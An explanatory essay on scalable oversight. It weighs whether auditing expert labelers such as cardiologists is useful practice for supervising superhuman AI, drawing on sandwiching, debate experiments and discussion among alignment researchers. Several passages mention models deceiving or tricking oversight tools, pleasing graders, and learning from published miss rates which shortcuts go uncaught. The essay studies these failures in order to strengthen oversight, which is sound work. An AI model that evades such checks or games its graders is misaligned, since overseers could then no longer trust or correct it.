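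The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the owner could study the relevant law for a year. This is impractical in ordinary life, but AI might provide something equivalent by simulating a very large team of the owner's copies. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person can't investigate every neighborhood in hundreds of cities, but many copies could each look into one feature of one neighborhood and pass their findings upward. Wentworth pointed out that this assumes the problem divides into small parts. Cotra agreed, and Christiano said that nobody knew whether it would work.

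Auditing cardiologists could provide some evidence on this point. The researcher could split the stent question into smaller ones about the patient's history, the guideline and the risk of bleeding, give each to a different non-expert, and check whether the combined answer matches the panel's. If it doesn't, the cardiologist's judgment may depend on how the parts fit together.

Wentworth's history is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Most business owners sign few contracts and never learn how a better one would have turned out. They can also buy insurance, rely on a firm's reputation or sue, so they have had less need to learn to judge the contract itself. Centuries of clients getting by without solving this problem show that it is hard to solve by accident, but they are less informative about what people could learn from making hundreds of similar decisions and getting a grade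 for each one.

But his examples are harder than an expert audit in one respect, because the lawyer has to find out what the client wants, whereas the cardiologist and the researcher both want the best answer for the patient. A method that worked for medical labels might therefore fail on tasks where people struggle to say what they want. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion, doubted that sandwiching could work for moral questions at all. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it, matching the experts' answers is not obviously a success.

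*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* similarly argues that someone who can't tell real experts from fake ones when hiring will also be unable to prompt a model to behave like a real expert, or to reward it for doing so. Critics replied that people hand over intellectual work all the time, because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. One response was that in most such cases the person could have done the work herself or only needed to satisfy other non-experts, and neither is true of a researcher who hands alignment work to an AI.

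Her own knowledge can change, however, and practice might show which people are good at this kind of judgment. Irving and Askell compared this with the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs were much better at forecasting world events than their peers and many professionals, and stayed better for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary people's forecasts for a year or two. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" who would be similarly good at judging debates.

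Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but auditors usually don't, so a developer looking for superjudges would have to pay people to grade the auditors' judgments. It would also have to find out whether the skill carries over between subjects. If a researcher audits cardiologists well but tax lawyers poorly, there is little reason to expect her skill to carry over to a superhuman model. Labeling projects are a good place to test this because they employ specialists in many fields.

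### Conditions that might not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky was cautiously positive about it compared with most other work in the field. But he worried that researchers would treat a successful experiment as a solution without noticing the conditions it depended on. The experiment might have succeeded only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, was under little optimization pressure, or was not capable enough to change the situations it later faced. He wanted researchers to list such conditions alongside their results.

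For the cardiologist, the list might include these:

- He doesn't study which mistakes this particular researcher tends to miss.
- He hasn't gone through thousands of rounds of training that rewarded him for her approval.
- His answers don't affect which questions patients ask next.

All three are likely true of an ordinary labeler but could be false of a widely used model. A developer could make some of them false for the labeler too, for example by showing the cardiologist which of his past errors the researcher accepted.

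Yudkowsky also noted that having people who are hard to fool evaluate a method is reliable only if researchers don't try too many times. If they try 20 useless checks, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A team that keeps adjusting its check until the senior panel approves should therefore test the final version on labels it hasn't used before.

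He was more hopeful about methods that look inside a model than about ones that only put pressure on it from outside. The researcher can't look inside the cardiologist's head, so auditing the cardiologist is practice only for outside methods. A developer could become very good at such audits and still know little about using tools that read a model's activations.

Hubinger worried that practical projects would spend most of their effort on details of a single subject. He would rather ask researchers to make a model answer honestly than to make it give good medical advice. Cotra replied that researchers given that goal might correct only the errors that people easily notice. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted product engineering. Expert audits have the same weakness, because a team could spend a year learning about stents, guidelines and brokers' contracts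 without learning anything that applies to another field.

He also thought the know-how and tools would probably develop anyway. Cotra agreed but guessed that a deliberate effort could produce them a couple of years sooner. Developers already have a commercial reason to find bad labels, so an audit adds new knowledge only if it goes beyond what they would do to get clean data.

Hubinger thought that developers would already have lost if a model was actively trying to trick their tools, and that the tools were meant to guide training so that such a model never develops. If he is right, the limits of expert audits are somewhat less serious, because a check that catches honest mistakes and attempts to please the grader could be valuable early in training, even if it would be useless against a model determined to deceive. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. Hubinger's view also requires developers to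 notice the early signs of deception in time, and they would need to practice this on models in training rather than on people.

### Practicing on models instead

In 2021, Cotra could claim only that GPT-3 might give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Today's models can answer questions about almost any specialty better than most AI researchers can. The researcher could simply ask a model about the man with the stent, judge its answer herself, and have cardiologists grade her judgment. This would be ordinary sandwiching, and she would be practicing on the kinds of mistakes models make.

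In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that current systems differ in many important ways from the future ones that worry them most. They expected sandwiching to provide experience with many, but not all, of the challenges. A cardiologist differs from a superhuman model in even more ways, so it is hard to see why a developer that could practice on only one would choose the cardiologist over a current model.

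Speed is another reason to use models. Sam Bowman has written that setting up a sandwiching experiment with enough people usually takes several weeks, and that each person needs at least tens of minutes per task. He therefore proposed letting a weaker model play the non-expert. For example, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only a short passage could question a model that has read the whole text. Once the basic setup worked, researchers could try a new method in a few hours.

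Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments and more than 75,000 from models in over 40. But the models were poor substitutes for the people. Groups of people were most accurate with weighted voting, while no way of combining the models' judgments significantly improved on the models' accuracy before the debate, even with more judges. A researcher who tested voting only on models might have rejected a method that helps people.

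Bowman also saw a problem with using weak and strong models that are versions of the same system, because their goals may not conflict. The weak model would then do best to ask the strong one for the answer and accept it, and researchers would learn nothing about oversight. They can create a conflict by telling the strong model to mislead, as debate experiments do. A reader suggested using chess, where a strong program could give a weak one mostly good advice but occasionally recommend moves from a program trained to lose subtly. The reader acknowledged that this reduced the problem to learning from a noisy signal, and Bowman wasn't sure whether that was a hard problem particular to alignment.

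An expert audit has a real human overseer but uses a person in place of the AI, while Bowman's proposed experiments have a real AI but use a model in place of the overseer. Irving and Askell expected lessons about human judgment to last longer than lessons about AI algorithms, because the algorithms will change more than people will. That was a good argument for using people as debaters in 2019, but models can now debate, so the most realistic practice is to have a person oversee a model.

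Auditing experts remains useful for long, messy tasks that models still do badly. It can also directly test whether the comparison with AI holds. A developer could collect several hundred medical questions, have cardiologists answer half and a model answer the rest, and hide the source of each answer from the researcher. She would use several checks, and a panel would grade her decisions. If the checks that worked best on the cardiologists also worked best on the model, audits of experts would deserve more weight as evidence about AI. If the two rankings had little in common, the developer should stop treating its labeling projects as practice for overseeing AI. Michael and colleagues did something like this when they repeated their debates with GPT-4.

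### Making an audit a better test

An ordinary audit is a weak test because nobody grades the researcher's decisions and few of the experts are trying to fool her. Developers could strengthen the test in several ways, but each costs money or creates other problems.

The most important change is a senior panel that stays out of the process until the end, as in sandwiching. If a panel member answers even one question from the researcher about stents, the developer can no longer tell how well the researcher would have done alone. Zhou and colleagues describe measuring an oversight method by the gap between what non-experts achieve with it and what experts achieve. In an audit, the developer would compare the labels the researcher accepted with those the panel would have accepted.

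Suppose three specialists each spend half an hour on each of 200 labels. At $375 an hour, the highest rate reported for radiologists, this costs $112,500. If the researcher is right on 85% of the labels, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. This is enough to show that a check works very badly, but not to rank checks of similar accuracy. To have an 80% chance of telling a check that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time, the developer would need about 900 labels for each, and the panel would cost about $1 million. Trying both checks on the same labels, with a different researcher for each check, would at least halve that cost.

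The developer could also pay some cardiologists to plant errors. Huang and colleagues planted errors without being specialists, but a cardiologist could write ones that would fool most doctors. A bonus for each error the researcher accepts would give the cardiologists a reason to practice, which addresses Irving and Askell's concern that experts are bad at lying. This change is the most likely to bring the 60% in the Bayes example closer to 30%.

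With 100 planted errors, the developer could estimate the share that the auditor misses to within about 10 percentage points. If each error takes a cardiologist two hours to write, at $375 an hour, the set costs $75,000. To keep the errors rare enough that the auditor doesn't suspect everything, the developer might plant one in every 20 labels, so she would have to audit 2,000. The developer must also remove every planted error before training, since any left in would teach the model dangerous medical advice. Some doctors will refuse to write convincing bad advice.

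To find out how quickly a check gets worse as the knowledge gap grows, the developer could have a researcher with no medical training, a medical student, a general practitioner and another cardiologist audit the same labels. The panel would have to grade the labels only once, but if each review takes 20 minutes, each additional auditor would need about 67 hours for 200 labels. The developer would also need several auditors at each level, because with only one it might mistake a student's unusual carefulness for the effect of medical school.

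Even a clear trend might not continue. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it, though they called this only an intuition. If they are right, all four auditors might do well even though a somewhat larger gap would make the check useless. Adding weaker auditors until the check fails would be a good way to look for such a threshold.

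Finally, developers could publish their miss rates, the share of wrong labels that their auditors accepted. They would also have to publish how many correct labels the auditors rejected, because an auditor who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Publishing only successful audits would be misleading. In the Bayes example, 61% of the checks that pass with cardiologists would fail on superhuman AI, and the unpublished failures would be more informative than the successes.

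Developers have reasons not to publish their audit results. Customers and rivals could use a miss rate to estimate how many bad medical labels may have gone into a model, and contracts with brokers may prohibit publishing details of the work. Labelers could learn from the report which shortcuts are unlikely to be caught, as could any model trained on it. Publishing the rates without the labels would reduce this risk, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer's grading.
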